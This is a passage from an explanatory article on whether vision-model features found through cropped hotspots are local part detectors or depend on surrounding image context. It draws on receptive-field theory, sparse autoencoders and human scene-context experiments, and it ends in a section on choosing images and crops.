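# Are Vision Model Concepts Local Parts or Context-Dependent Interpretations?

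## What a feature's hotspot shows and what a crop leaves out

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and turns it, layer by layer, into numbers used for a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or matching the photograph to a caption. It computes thousands of intermediate quantities along the way, and interpretability researchers try to work out what each one responds to. They call these quantities *features*. A feature can be a neuron, a channel (one neuron repeated at every position of the image) or a learned direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Its value, called its activation, is high for some inputs and low for others, and the feature "fires" where its activation is high.

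Researchers usually explain a feature by finding the images in a large collection on which it fires most strongly, then looking at the place in each image where it peaks. The method is quick and often gives a convincing answer, but it assumes that the place where a feature fires contains the evidence that made it fire.

Suppose a feature in a late layer fires most strongly on photographs of roaring lions, shouting people and barking dogs. The model splits each 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of 16-pixel squares, and the feature has a value at each of the 196 positions. These values are the feature's *activation map*. On one lion photograph, the map is near zero over the grass and the mane and peaks on a few squares over the jaws, which are the *hotspot*. A researcher who cuts out the hotspot and discards the rest has a *crop*. A page of such crops from different photographs shows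 open mouths, so the obvious label for the feature is "open mouth".

*Context* is everything the researcher cropped out: the lion's eyes, its wrinkled nose, its body and the grass. (In experiments on a whole object, the context is everything outside that object.) The model used the entire photograph to compute the activation that led the researcher to the jaws, and nobody has yet run it on the crop. The example is invented, but Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) measured a similar case in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose along with the open mouth.

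### How the rest of the image reaches one position

Whether the eyes can affect a value at the jaws depends on how the model moves information around. In a convolutional network, each layer slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across the output of the layer below. A kernel three pixels wide gives each position access to its immediate neighbours. The next layer does the same with the results, so access widens with depth: after three such layers, one position depends on a stretch of seven pixels. The *theoretical receptive field* is the whole region of the input that could affect a given value. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

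$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Strides multiply, so the field grows fast. It is 212 pixels wide for VGG-16, a network from 2014, and 483 for ResNet-50, from 2015. On a 224-pixel image, then, even a final-layer position near the corner of ResNet-50's grid can in principle depend on every pixel.

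In practice most of those pixels hardly matter. A pixel near the centre of the field connects to the output through a great many paths, and a pixel at the edge through very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore define the *effective receptive field* as the region of input pixels with a non-negligible impact on the output. Their measure of impact is the partial derivative $\partial y / \partial x$, the rate at which the output $y$ changes when the pixel $x$ changes slightly. For a stack of $n$ layers with uniform kernels of width $k$ and a stride of one, they prove that impact falls away from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve with standard deviation

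$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With three-pixel kernels, 20 layers give a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide and an effective field with a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. Increasing the depth to 80 layers makes the theoretical field roughly four times as wide, at 161 pixels, but only doubles the standard deviation of the effective field, to about 7.3 pixels.

The proof covers simplified networks, but Luo and colleagues found the same gap in trained ones. In a network for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, while the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it. The effective field covered a small part of the theoretical one, which makes it easier to explain a feature with a small piece of an image. But training widened the effective field by half, so the network had learned to use more of the surroundings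 than it did with its initial weights.

A vision transformer has no such gradual widening. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the standard design. The model cuts the image into squares, flattens the pixels of each square into a list, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, the *patch token*. It adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position, and it puts one extra token, the class token, in front of the sequence to collect a summary of the image. Every layer then updates all the tokens by self-attention:

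$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

Here $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens from the layer below, LN rescales them, and MSA is the attention step. For each token, MSA compares it with all the tokens in the image, turns the comparisons into weights, and produces a weighted sum of information from all of them. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. A small network then processes each token separately. The theoretical receptive field of a patch token is therefore the whole image from the first layer on, so it doesn't show how much of the image the model actually uses.

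*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far each attention head reaches by averaging, over 5,000 images, the distance between a token and the positions it draws on. The lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while every head in the highest layers was long-range. The short-range heads had to be learned, and large transformers trained on ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million images, did not develop them in their early layers. These models performed much worse than those trained on some 300 million images.

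Because of the last term in the equation, the layer adds its result to the old token instead of overwriting it. The contents of the original square therefore carry over from layer to layer, and long-range heads do not make every token a blend of the whole scene. Raghu and colleagues found that effective receptive fields became much more global midway through the network but still depended strongly on the token's own patch. That dependence was far weaker when measured just before the addition. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) reports a similar pattern in a mid-sized transformer at three patch sizes, where the central patch was bright and the others were used slightly. The spread was wider in larger models.

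A token over the lion's jaws therefore probably carries mostly information about the jaws and some about the rest of the image. This may not hold for the open-mouth feature, because Raghu and colleagues averaged over all channels and over 32 images, and such an average could hide a few features that depend strongly on distant pixels. For this reason, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) argue in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* that an explanation needs an *instance-specific* effective receptive field, which scores every pixel's contribution to one feature in one image.

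### Where the features and their labels come from

Many single neurons are hard to use as features because they respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the convolutional network InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No single label would fit a page of crops for that neuron. Much recent work therefore takes its features from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second, small network that represents the first network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

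In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to vision transformers, the input is the vector $x$ of one patch token at one layer. The encoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per feature. For each feature, the encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ from the token, measures how well the result lines up with that feature's row, and adds a constant from $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. ReLU sets negative results to zero. A decoder then approximates the token as a sum of the active features, each with its own direction and strength: $\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of activity in $f(x)$, and the second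 penalty pushes most features to zero on any given patch. Some variants keep only the largest activations instead of using the second penalty. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) does this with CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. For the smallest model, it expands tokens of 768 numbers into a dictionary of 24,576 features and keeps an average of 30 active per token.

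The open-mouth feature would be one row in such a dictionary, a list of 768 weights with no name. Someone has to name thousands of these features, and the top-activating patches are the easiest evidence to get. One pass over an image collection ranks the patches for every feature, each patch token corresponds to a known location in its image, and people are good at spotting what a set of pictures has in common. There is also evidence that the patches help. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model (2025)*, annotators labelled about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer across three models. They found features significantly easier to interpret when the display included the strongest patch and the strongest class as well as the strongest image. However, annotators could find a feature easy to interpret and still label it wrongly.

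An SAE feature can depend on other parts of the image even though the encoder takes only one patch token, because by a late layer that token has been through many rounds of attention. If the lion's eyes altered the vector at the jaws in layer 8, an SAE on layer 10 encodes the altered vector, and nothing in its equation separates the contribution of the eyes from that of the jaws.

### Three questions that a crop runs together

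In an ordinary feature explanation, the crop's outline marks where the feature fires. Viewers treat the crop's contents as the pixels the feature needs and infer the feature's meaning from them. Only the outline comes directly from the activation map.

The clearest cases of features that fire in one place but depend on another come from DINO, a vision transformer that learns from images without captions. *Into the Rabbit Hull (2025)* describes a group of "Elsewhere" concepts that fire widely over an image but not on the main object. They look like background detectors, but they stop firing when the object is removed, even though the background remains. Crops of such a feature might show grass, sky and wall, so a researcher would label it as background and miss its dependence on the object, which every crop left out. Across a wide range of ImageNet classes, the few most important concepts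 for a class typically included an Elsewhere concept.

Hotspots can also move while the pixels stay the same. Ro and colleagues cut two overlapping windows from one image, with the second window one patch further down and to the right. The patches in the shared area are identical except for their position in the grid and a thin strip of surroundings. For each feature, they computed how far its activation would have to travel across the shared area to turn one map into the other, and averaged this distance over the feature's five strongest images. Many features hardly moved, but others jumped to different patches. Those that jumped fired mainly on "outlier tokens", which are patch tokens with unusually large values. Earlier research had found these tokens mostly in uniform background areas and had linked them to information about the image as a whole. In the smallest CLIP model, the features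 that jumped had an average activation of about 83 on outlier tokens and under 2 on the rest. The hotspot of such a feature may be a patch of background, such as a blank wall, that the model uses to store information about the whole image.

Kim and colleagues describe a "Yawning animal" feature that activates over distant regions, and its strongest patch can land on an incidental spot. They also describe features of the class token, which have no location, so there is nothing to crop.

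The open-mouth feature is easier to misread than any of these because its crops look right. Its map peaks on the jaws whether the feature responds to jaws alone or only to jaws together with eyes and a nose, so two features that differ in this way could produce the same hotspots on the same photographs.

Knowing which pixels activate a feature would still not settle what the feature means. If its top images all show roaring lions, it could represent "open mouth", "teeth", "dark hollow with a red rim" or "aggression". Olah and colleagues note that people lack clear language for distinguishing "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector. Crops from natural photographs will rarely separate the two, since the texture and the object usually appear together. A feature's apparent meaning also depends on which images are examined. Stevens and colleagues searched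 an SAE on DINOv2, a successor of DINO, for a feature that responds to Brazil. They found one that fired on their pictures of Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

### Part detectors or readings of a region

Researchers disagree mainly about which of these cases are typical, and less about the cases themselves. On one view, best known from the work of Olah and colleagues, features detect parts, and later layers combine the parts into larger things. In InceptionV1 they traced a dog-head detector back to detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector back to wheels and windows. Their evidence goes well beyond crops. For the network's curve detectors, they generated artificial curves at many angles and on different backgrounds, and the neurons fired near the expected angle each time. They also found that the weights formed the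 shape of the curve, and that weights they set by hand largely reproduced the behaviour. This is about as strong as the evidence for any feature gets, but curve detectors are in an early layer, and Olah and colleagues concede that some of these tests take much more effort for something like a dog head.

Evidence from transformers also supports this view. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, early layers mostly detect patterns that fit within a patch. One feature detects L-shaped corners but fails when the same corner straddles two patches. More surprisingly, locality seems to persist through the final layer. Ro and colleagues trained their SAEs on that layer, and features whose hotspots stayed in place made up 71%, 85% and 68% of the dictionaries for three CLIP models. Removing those features from the smallest model lowered its score on a pixel-labelling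 task from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the unstable ones left the score almost unchanged at 26.0.

These percentages from Ro and colleagues show that most hotspots stay anchored to the same content under a small shift, but not whether a crop of that content alone would be enough to produce the activation. A shift of one patch leaves the lion's eyes and nose in both windows, so a feature that needed the whole face would keep firing at the jaws and would count as stable. The score also compares only the shapes of the two maps, after scaling each to the same total, so it would not register a drop in overall strength.

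The opposing view holds that a late feature represents the model's interpretation of a region, given the whole scene. A dark oval can be a mouth, a cave or the inside of a handbag, and a transformer can draw on the rest of the image from its first layer onward to tell which. The feature at the jaws would then represent a conclusion about the jaws based partly on other parts of the image. The "Elsewhere" concepts are the extreme case. A milder case, from the study of 6,600, is a feature halfway up a transformer that fires on the foreheads of many different animals. A square of forehead contains little besides fur or skin, so it is hard to see how the model could pick it out without information about the face around it. The weakness of this view is that a model with access to context may not use it. Effective receptive fields centre on the token's own patch, and striking examples do not establish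 how a typical feature behaves.

The two views are closer than they sound, since a part detector may cover a large area. If a dog-head feature combines eyes and snout but peaks on the snout, a tight crop of the snout will weaken its activation, which is consistent with the feature being a part detector. A crop can test the disagreement only if it contains everything the label names, which for "open mouth" means the entire mouth.

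If the model is given only the crop of the lion's mouth, the part-detector view predicts an activation close to the one in the full photograph, because the eyes, mane and grass contribute little. If the feature instead represents an interpretation of the scene, the activation should fall, and it should fall most when the mouth is ambiguous by itself, so a blurred muzzle should lose more activation than a clear set of teeth. In the reverse test, the mouth is covered and the rest of the lion is left visible. A mouth detector should then stop activating, whereas a feature that draws on the whole face might keep part of its activation. The answer need not be the same for every feature, and a single model can contain both the corner detector and the "Elsewhere" concept.

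The model takes a full image as input, so testing a crop requires filling the space around it, and even a grey or blurred fill is a context. The test also doesn't measure how the crop looks to a person. Someone may immediately recognise an open mouth in a crop that barely activates the feature, and the label they write will then be wrong about the feature even though it describes the crop correctly.

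## How surroundings change what people recognise

Crops can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making objects harder to recognise. Wischnewski and Peelen (2021), in *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition*, give the example of a truck at night, which people recognise easily in the full picture but not when it is cut out. With enough light, they recognise it either way. The truck's pixels are the same in the night photograph and in its crop, so the surroundings must make the difference.

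Psychologists have studied how surroundings change what people recognise since the early 1970s, and they ran into two problems that also arise when testing a model feature. First, removing an object's surroundings always means replacing them with something else. Second, a person who gives the right answer may have inferred it from the scene without seeing the object any better.

### Seeing the object or guessing it

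In the first experiments, Irving Biederman and colleagues found that people were better at identifying and finding objects in coherent scenes than in scrambled ones, according to *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* (Gong, Xuan and colleagues, 2017). In 1982, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz studied objects that violate their usual relations to a scene. Their participants read the name of an object, saw a scene, and judged whether the object was in it, according to *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*. Early experiments of this type used line drawings, and people detected a fire hydrant on a street faster and more accurately than a sofa on a street.

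The measure of accuracy was $d'$, a score that is meant to separate the ability to tell presence from absence from a general readiness to say yes:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, $F$ is the share when it is absent (the false alarms), and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

Hollingworth and Henderson objected in 1998 that someone who has just read "fire hydrant" expects a hydrant on a street, and so says yes more often to street scenes whether or not they contain one. Biederman's participants did give more false alarms for consistent scenes, but the analysis pooled the false alarms from both kinds of scene. This overestimates sensitivity ($d'$) in consistent scenes and underestimates it in inconsistent ones. Suppose people score 80% hits and 30% false alarms in consistent scenes, and 66% hits and 17% false alarms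 in inconsistent scenes. Calculated separately, $d'$ is 1.37 for both, so the scene makes no difference to what people can see. With a pooled false-alarm rate of 23.5%, $d'$ becomes 1.56 for consistent scenes and 1.13 for inconsistent ones, a difference created entirely by the pooling.

Hollingworth and Henderson reran the study with separate false-alarm rates. In another version, they showed the scene first and then asked which of two objects it had contained. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, say that this later work had difficulty replicating the benefit of a consistent scene. Under the resulting functional isolation model, people process the object and scene independently, and the scene affects only which answer they choose.

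Other researchers responded by not telling people what to look for. In 2004, Davenport and Potter pasted objects into photographs of fitting or unfitting scenes, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. They showed each picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, and asked people to type the object's name. People named objects more accurately in fitting scenes. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian with twelve participants and the original 28 pictures. Accuracy was 77.4% in fitting scenes and 56.0% in unfitting ones. Five raters scored the answers without seeing the backgrounds, so the scenes could not influence their scores.

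A priest's robes may match the colours of a church, so some of that gap could come from visual similarity. Munneke and colleagues therefore made a second set of pictures in greyscale. They paired objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp, and swapped them between an outdoor and an indoor scene. The gap shrank but remained, at 63.0% against 49.7%.

They also tested whether it helps to know where to look. In one experiment, a small cross marked the object's position in advance on two trials out of three. In another, a red rectangle appeared around the object on half the trials. The cross affected accuracy, which was 59.6% when it was on the correct side and 39.4% when it was on the wrong side. But the effect of the scene was about the same with and without help. Across both experiments, the 32 participants named 54.3% of objects in fitting scenes and 47.6% in unfitting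 ones. Directing people's attention to a region evidently doesn't stop its surroundings from affecting what they recognise, and the same may be true of drawing an outline around a hotspot.

Free naming weakens the objection that viewers are guessing, but does not rule it out. Viewers are not given the word "priest", but someone who glimpses a robed figure and a church can still infer that the figure is probably a priest. Naming scores alone do not show whether a viewer made this inference or saw the figure more clearly.

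### How much context, and which parts of it

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) examined different aspects of context separately, whereas experiments with fitting and unfitting scenes treat context as simply right or wrong. It reports ten experiments, each with 80 online participants. The 2,259 photographs showed objects from 55 categories in four sizes, from about one degree of visual angle to about eight. A thumbnail at arm's length covers between one and two degrees. Participants saw a box marking where the object would be, then saw the image, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments, and typed a one-word answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched any answer from a separate group who saw the full picture with no time limit.

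When people could see only the contents of the box, their accuracy rose from 14% for the smallest objects to 67% for the largest. Showing the full photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. People rely on context when the object itself provides little information, and hardly at all when it is large and clear.

To vary the amount of context, Zhang and colleagues defined a context–object ratio:

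$$CO = \frac{\text{image area} - \text{object area}}{\text{object area}}$$

They tested ratios from 0, where nothing surrounds the object, up to 128, and more context led to better recognition.

Even blurred context helped people recognise objects. When a Gaussian filter blurred everything except the object, in images of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, people did as well as with the untouched photograph up to a standard deviation of 8 pixels. At 32 pixels, they did no better than with the object's box alone. Although blurring the object affected far fewer pixels, it reduced accuracy more than blurring the context by the same amount, except for the smallest objects. Human vision is blurred away from the point of gaze, which may be why people tolerate a blurred background.

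Layout also mattered. Zhang and colleagues cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, leaving the piece with the object in place. A two-by-two shuffle had no effect, but four-by-four and eight-by-eight shuffles lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the quarter of the photograph kept intact around the object in the two-by-two version was enough. Every version contains the same pixels, so the loss with finer grids must come from their arrangement or from the extra seams.

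Another experiment replaced the background with an artificial texture that had the same low-level statistics as the original scene but no recognisable content. People did slightly worse with this texture than with the box alone, so the benefit of the real background does not come from having roughly the right colours and contours nearby.

In the congruence experiment, Zhang and colleagues cut objects out and pasted them into other photographs, whose backgrounds came from pictures of either the same class of object (congruent) or a different class (incongruent). *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists human accuracy on these images by object size. The figures differ a little from those of the first experiment but follow the same pattern.

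| Object size (degrees) | Original photograph | Pasted into congruent scene | Pasted into incongruent scene | Box only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 56.0% | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| 1.75–2.25 | 66.8% | 48.6% | 22.3% | 38.9% |
| 3.5–4.5 | 78.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% | 62.0% |
| 7–9 | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 77.4% |

At every size, people recognised objects less well in an incongruent scene than with no scene. Replacing a background is therefore different from removing it. If recognition drops after a replacement, the old context may have helped, the new one may have misled people, or both.

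The results for congruent scenes are more surprising. Pasting the smallest objects into another scene of the right kind cut accuracy from 56.0% to 18.8%, and for the largest objects, people were less accurate than with the box alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pasted object may be the wrong size relative to its neighbours or have unnatural edges, and that the original photograph may hold cues that no other photograph shares. Whatever the cause, people lost most of the benefit of the original context when small objects were moved to a similar scene. An experimenter who compared only the original photograph with the incongruent one would have attributed the whole difference to the meaning of the scene.

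Bomatter and colleagues avoided cutting and pasting by building their scenes in a 3D simulator of furnished apartments. This let them break one rule at a time across 36 classes of household object. They lifted an object 25 centimetres so that it floated, put it in a room or on a surface where people rarely find it, or enlarged it to two, three or four times its normal size. They also combined floating with an unlikely place. For comparison, they rendered each object in its normal place and surrounded by either plain grey or random black and white pixels. They recruited 400 people per experiment and gave them the same task as before.

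Each violation lowered accuracy, most of all for small objects. Small floating objects were slightly harder to name than the same objects with no context, and those that were both floating and in an unlikely place were much harder. The drop for enlarged objects is the most striking, because they cover more of the image and should be easier to recognise. People must be using the sizes of nearby things to interpret the object, so a background with all the right contents can still mislead if its scale is wrong for the object.

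### Combined late or changed from the start

All of these scores are consistent with either of two accounts of what happens in the brain. In the first, separate pathways process the object and the scene, and later regions combine the results to reach a decision without changing the object's representation. In the second, information about the scene feeds back into the visual cortex and changes how the object is represented there.

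The same two possibilities exist for a vision model. Its answer can depend on the background even if every feature is local, because a final layer can add evidence for "grass" to evidence for "mane". A change in the answer after a background swap therefore does not show that any given feature depends on context. Testing that requires measuring the feature itself. Brain researchers faced a similar problem and tried to solve it by measuring the object representation directly.

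Brandman and Peelen (2017) asked people to sort degraded objects into nine categories. People got only 37% right when they saw the objects alone, but more than 70% right when they saw them in their original scenes. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* (Peelen, 2025) describes how Brandman and Peelen measured the effect in the brain. They trained a classifier (a statistical program that sorts patterns into categories) to tell animate from inanimate objects, using brain activity recorded while people looked at clear, isolated objects. They then applied it to activity from the object-selective part of the visual cortex while people looked at the degraded objects. The classifier was significantly more accurate when the degraded objects were in their scenes than when they were alone.

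The important control was the scene with no object, from which the classifier could not decode an object category. Willems and Peelen (2021), in *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, report that decoding was higher for the object in its scene than for the object and the scene added together. If the visual cortex merely held object and scene information side by side, adding a scene with no category information should not have improved decoding. Decoding scores do not have to be additive, but the argument hardly depends on this because the scene alone contributed nothing.

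In magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with fine timing, information about the degraded object's category peaked 160–180 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again at 280–300 milliseconds. Only the second peak was higher with the scene than without it. The brain seems to encode the degraded object as it is first, then use the scene to improve that encoding about a tenth of a second later.

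Objects also affect how the brain represents the scenes around them. Brandman and Peelen (2023), in *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, blurred indoor and outdoor scenes until they were hard to categorise and recorded brain activity from 28 people. Adding a clear object made it easier to decode from that activity whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, at about 310–330 milliseconds. The scene category could never be decoded from the object alone, and the scenes used to train the classifier did not contain the object. So the same object can be the thing studied in one experiment and the context in another.

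Decoding has a weakness as evidence for the second account. By 300 milliseconds, a person may already have worked out that the smudge is a car and be picturing one, which could produce car-like activity in the visual cortex. Wischnewski and Peelen therefore interfered with the cortex instead of only recording its activity. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts a small area of cortex. If disrupting the object area at a particular time lowers accuracy, then recognition depends on that area at that time.

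They registered their predictions in advance and tested 72 people in three groups of 24. Each group received stimulation to a different brain area: the scene-selective occipital place area, the object-selective lateral occipital cortex, or the early visual cortex, where processing begins. In a separate session, they had confirmed that stimulating the assigned area had an effect in each person. Participants saw a picture for 33 milliseconds and chose among eight categories, such as bird, car and train. Some pictures showed an intact object on grey, and others showed a pixelated object in its scene. Two stimulation pulses arrived early (60 and 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared), in the middle (160 and 200) or late (260 and 300).

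The two tasks were equally hard, with 75.8% correct for isolated objects and 76.7% for pixelated objects in scenes, but they depended on the two brain areas differently. Stimulating the scene area lowered accuracy for objects in scenes, but only in the middle window, and never affected accuracy for isolated objects. Stimulating the object area impaired recognition of isolated objects in the middle window. It also impaired recognition of objects in scenes, moderately in the middle window and most in the late one. The second account predicts this order, with the scene area needed first and the object area still needed about 100 milliseconds later, when the scene information would reach it.

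Wischnewski and Peelen predicted that the early visual cortex would matter in the middle window mainly for objects in scenes, but it mattered for isolated objects instead. They also concede that the late effect in the object area might reflect local recurrence, which is further processing within that area without feedback from outside. The stimulation results alone cannot rule this out, but Wischnewski and Peelen consider it unlikely because of the 2017 findings, in which the scene improved the object area's representation even though that area held no object information from the scene alone.

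Wischnewski and Peelen pixelated the objects in scenes but left the isolated ones intact, so the two tasks differed in image quality as well as in context. Perhaps the object area needs extra time for any object that is hard to see. Pixelated objects without a scene would have been the natural control, but the study left them out because people recognise so few of them that the comparison would have been unequal. The case for a changed representation therefore depends on both methods, since each addresses a weakness in the other.

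In timing experiments by Zhang and colleagues, people lost some of the benefit of context when a patterned mask replaced the picture after 50 to 100 milliseconds, but they recognised objects in the box just as well as before. A mask shown after 200 milliseconds did not reduce the benefit. Researchers use such masks to interrupt feedback and recurrent processing, so the benefit probably depends on that processing. A scene shown without its object for just 25 milliseconds, then removed, also helped people name the object that followed.

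The brain evidence favours a changed representation, at least for degraded objects, but it doesn't show whether a given model works that way. Most vision models compute in one pass, with no feedback. In a transformer, attention can take the place of feedback, and a researcher can read the tokens directly at every layer, without magnetic equipment or a classifier trained on noisy recordings.

### Where the effect shrinks

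Many of the large effects of surroundings were found with objects that were tiny, degraded or visible for a fraction of a second. When the object is easy to see, the scene may add nothing. Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow (2023), in *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects*, placed 3D models of objects on backgrounds where they did or did not belong. They showed each model either from the front or tipped forwards or backwards by 120 degrees, an angle from which people rarely see objects such as chairs. Their 32 participants read a word and then decided whether the object matched it. The background affected accuracy only for the tipped objects.

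Kallmayer and colleagues note that scores were high throughout, which leaves little room for a scene to help with the frontal views. The results could also reflect response bias, because the word came before the picture, as in Biederman's task, and the analysis kept only the trials on which word and object matched. A tendency to say yes when the word fits the background would raise accuracy on those trials, probably more so when the object is hard to make out. Without false alarms there is no way to calculate a separate $d'$, so the earlier objection about bias applies here too.

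Studies also disagree on whether fitting scenes help people recognise objects, or whether only unfitting scenes have an effect, by making recognition harder. The answer depends on the baseline, and each baseline has flaws. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (Lauer, Schmidt and Võ, 2021) used images with shuffled pixels as its baseline. People recognised objects no better on fitting scenes than on shuffled pixels, but clearly worse on unfitting scenes. An earlier study from the same group had found that fitting scenes helped and unfitting scenes hurt. Lauer and colleagues point out that shuffled pixels keep the overall colour, so a yellowish field may still hint at sand, and that their objects sat on small grey squares that made them easy to separate from any background.

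The researchers mainly wanted to find out how little context can still have an effect. They reduced each scene to a close-up of a typical material, such as bathroom tiles or forest leaves, with no layout or other objects. In a naming task with 23 participants, people did better with a fitting material than an unfitting one, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). In a second experiment, the researchers recorded electrical brain activity. Two responses that typically follow something out of place, at roughly 300 and 400 milliseconds, were about as strong for materials as for whole scenes.

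The two studies made different comparisons, which could explain why this result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose textures gave no help. Zhang and colleagues compared having a texture from the right scene with having no background at all, so any small benefit had to outweigh the distraction of a busy pattern. Lauer and colleagues compared a right material with a wrong one, so the distraction cancels out. Materials may therefore carry some information about the object without making it easier to recognise than it would be with no background.

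Markov and Võ showed participants a scene, then an object on top of it for 100 milliseconds. Participants reported the object's state (how far open a laptop was, or how full a glass was) by choosing from 20 steps. Guessing from the scene should not help much, because a kitchen makes a glass more likely than a stapler but gives little indication of how full the glass is. As a baseline, they overlaid a scene that fit the object and one that did not, at equal strength.

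Across the two experiments with this baseline (116 people, counting only the first time each person saw an object), fitting scenes did not reduce the error. Unfitting scenes raised it by about 9%, or roughly a third of one step. The type of scene accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in error. Participants' ratings of how well object and scene went together predicted the error better, but still explained under 1% of the variation. Markov and Võ take this as evidence that context affects the fine detail of how an object is represented. The effect recurred, but it is tiny. Participants also had to judge the fit between object and scene, so an odd pairing may have drawn some of their attention away from the object.

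### What a tester can borrow

Researchers can adapt the human experiments to models by varying how much context surrounds a hotspot, how sharp that context is, how it is arranged and how well it fits the hotspot, while leaving the hotspot unchanged. Measurement is simpler than in the human experiments, because a feature's activation replaces the typed answer and there is no response bias to correct for. Response bias returns when people have to predict a feature's response from its label. The human thresholds do not carry over, because a model has no point of gaze and may tolerate much more or much less blur than people do.

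Varying the amount of context is the most direct extension of the crop. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a hotspot of one patch has a context–object ratio of 195 in the full image, 24 in a five-by-five crop around it, and 8 in a three-by-three crop. Measuring the activation at several ratios shows how far from the hotspot the relevant evidence lies, which a single crop cannot show. Zhang and colleagues kept the object in the same place in every condition. The equivalent here is to keep the hotspot at its original position and scale, because a transformer's tokens also encode position.

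Blurring the surroundings separates the effects of coarse context from those of fine context. If the image shrinks from 1,280 pixels wide to 224, the 8-pixel blur that preserved the benefit of context for people becomes about 1.4 pixels, and the 32-pixel blur that removed it becomes about 5.6. For the roaring lion, strong blur would remove the eyes and the wrinkled nose but leave a tawny shape on green. A feature that stays active under strong blur but not when the background is replaced with grey depends on colour or rough layout, while one whose activation drops as soon as the eyes become indistinct depends on the face. Blurring the hotspot by the same amount provides a comparison.

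Scrambling an image keeps its content but destroys the arrangement, so it can be used to distinguish a feature that responds to eyes anywhere in the image from one that responds to them only above the mouth. The four-by-four and eight-by-eight grids from the human experiments don't suit a transformer, because on a 224-pixel image their pieces are 56 and 28 pixels wide and cut through the model's 16-pixel patches. A seven-by-seven grid has pieces of exactly two patches by two, so every patch stays whole and only its neighbours change.

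Congruence needs the most care, as the drop from 56.0% to 18.8% shows. A useful comparison includes all four conditions in the table: the original image, a matching background, a mismatched background and no background. The matching and mismatched images both contain a pasted object, so the difference in results between them reflects the kind of scene. The difference between the original and the matching background reflects the damage done by pasting and anything particular to the original photograph. For the "no background" condition, human studies have used plain grey, shuffled pixels and a blend of two scenes. A result that holds for only one of these may be due to the fill rather than the missing background.

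Which background counts as matching depends on what the feature might be using. Moving the whole lion to a beach would test whether the grass contributes, but it would leave the eyes and nose in place. To test whether those contribute, a researcher would have to put the jaws into another lion's face, and then into something without a face.

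## Choosing the images and cutting the crops

To test a hotspot, a researcher first picks it out of a large image collection, and how they pick it can affect the result. They rank images or patches, locate each peak, and choose how large a window to cut around it. Some methods also enlarge the crop and run it through the model again.

According to Han and colleagues, researchers today usually inspect SAE features by ranking single patches. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) is a small example. Sharma trained a convolutional network to recognise 70 aircraft families and took the activations from its last stage, a 7-by-7 grid, giving 49 vectors per image. An SAE turned each vector into 8,192 features. For each feature, Sharma ranked all the patches in the test images and saved the top 50 with the images they came from.

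Patches are more useful than whole images in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that a feature there often fires on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image gives little idea of what activated it. The search can also start from a region of interest. Stevens and colleagues highlight some patches in an image, add up their SAE activations, take the strongest features, and look for other images that maximise those features. This would be a quick way to find features for the lion's jaws, but it also ends by ranking images by activation.

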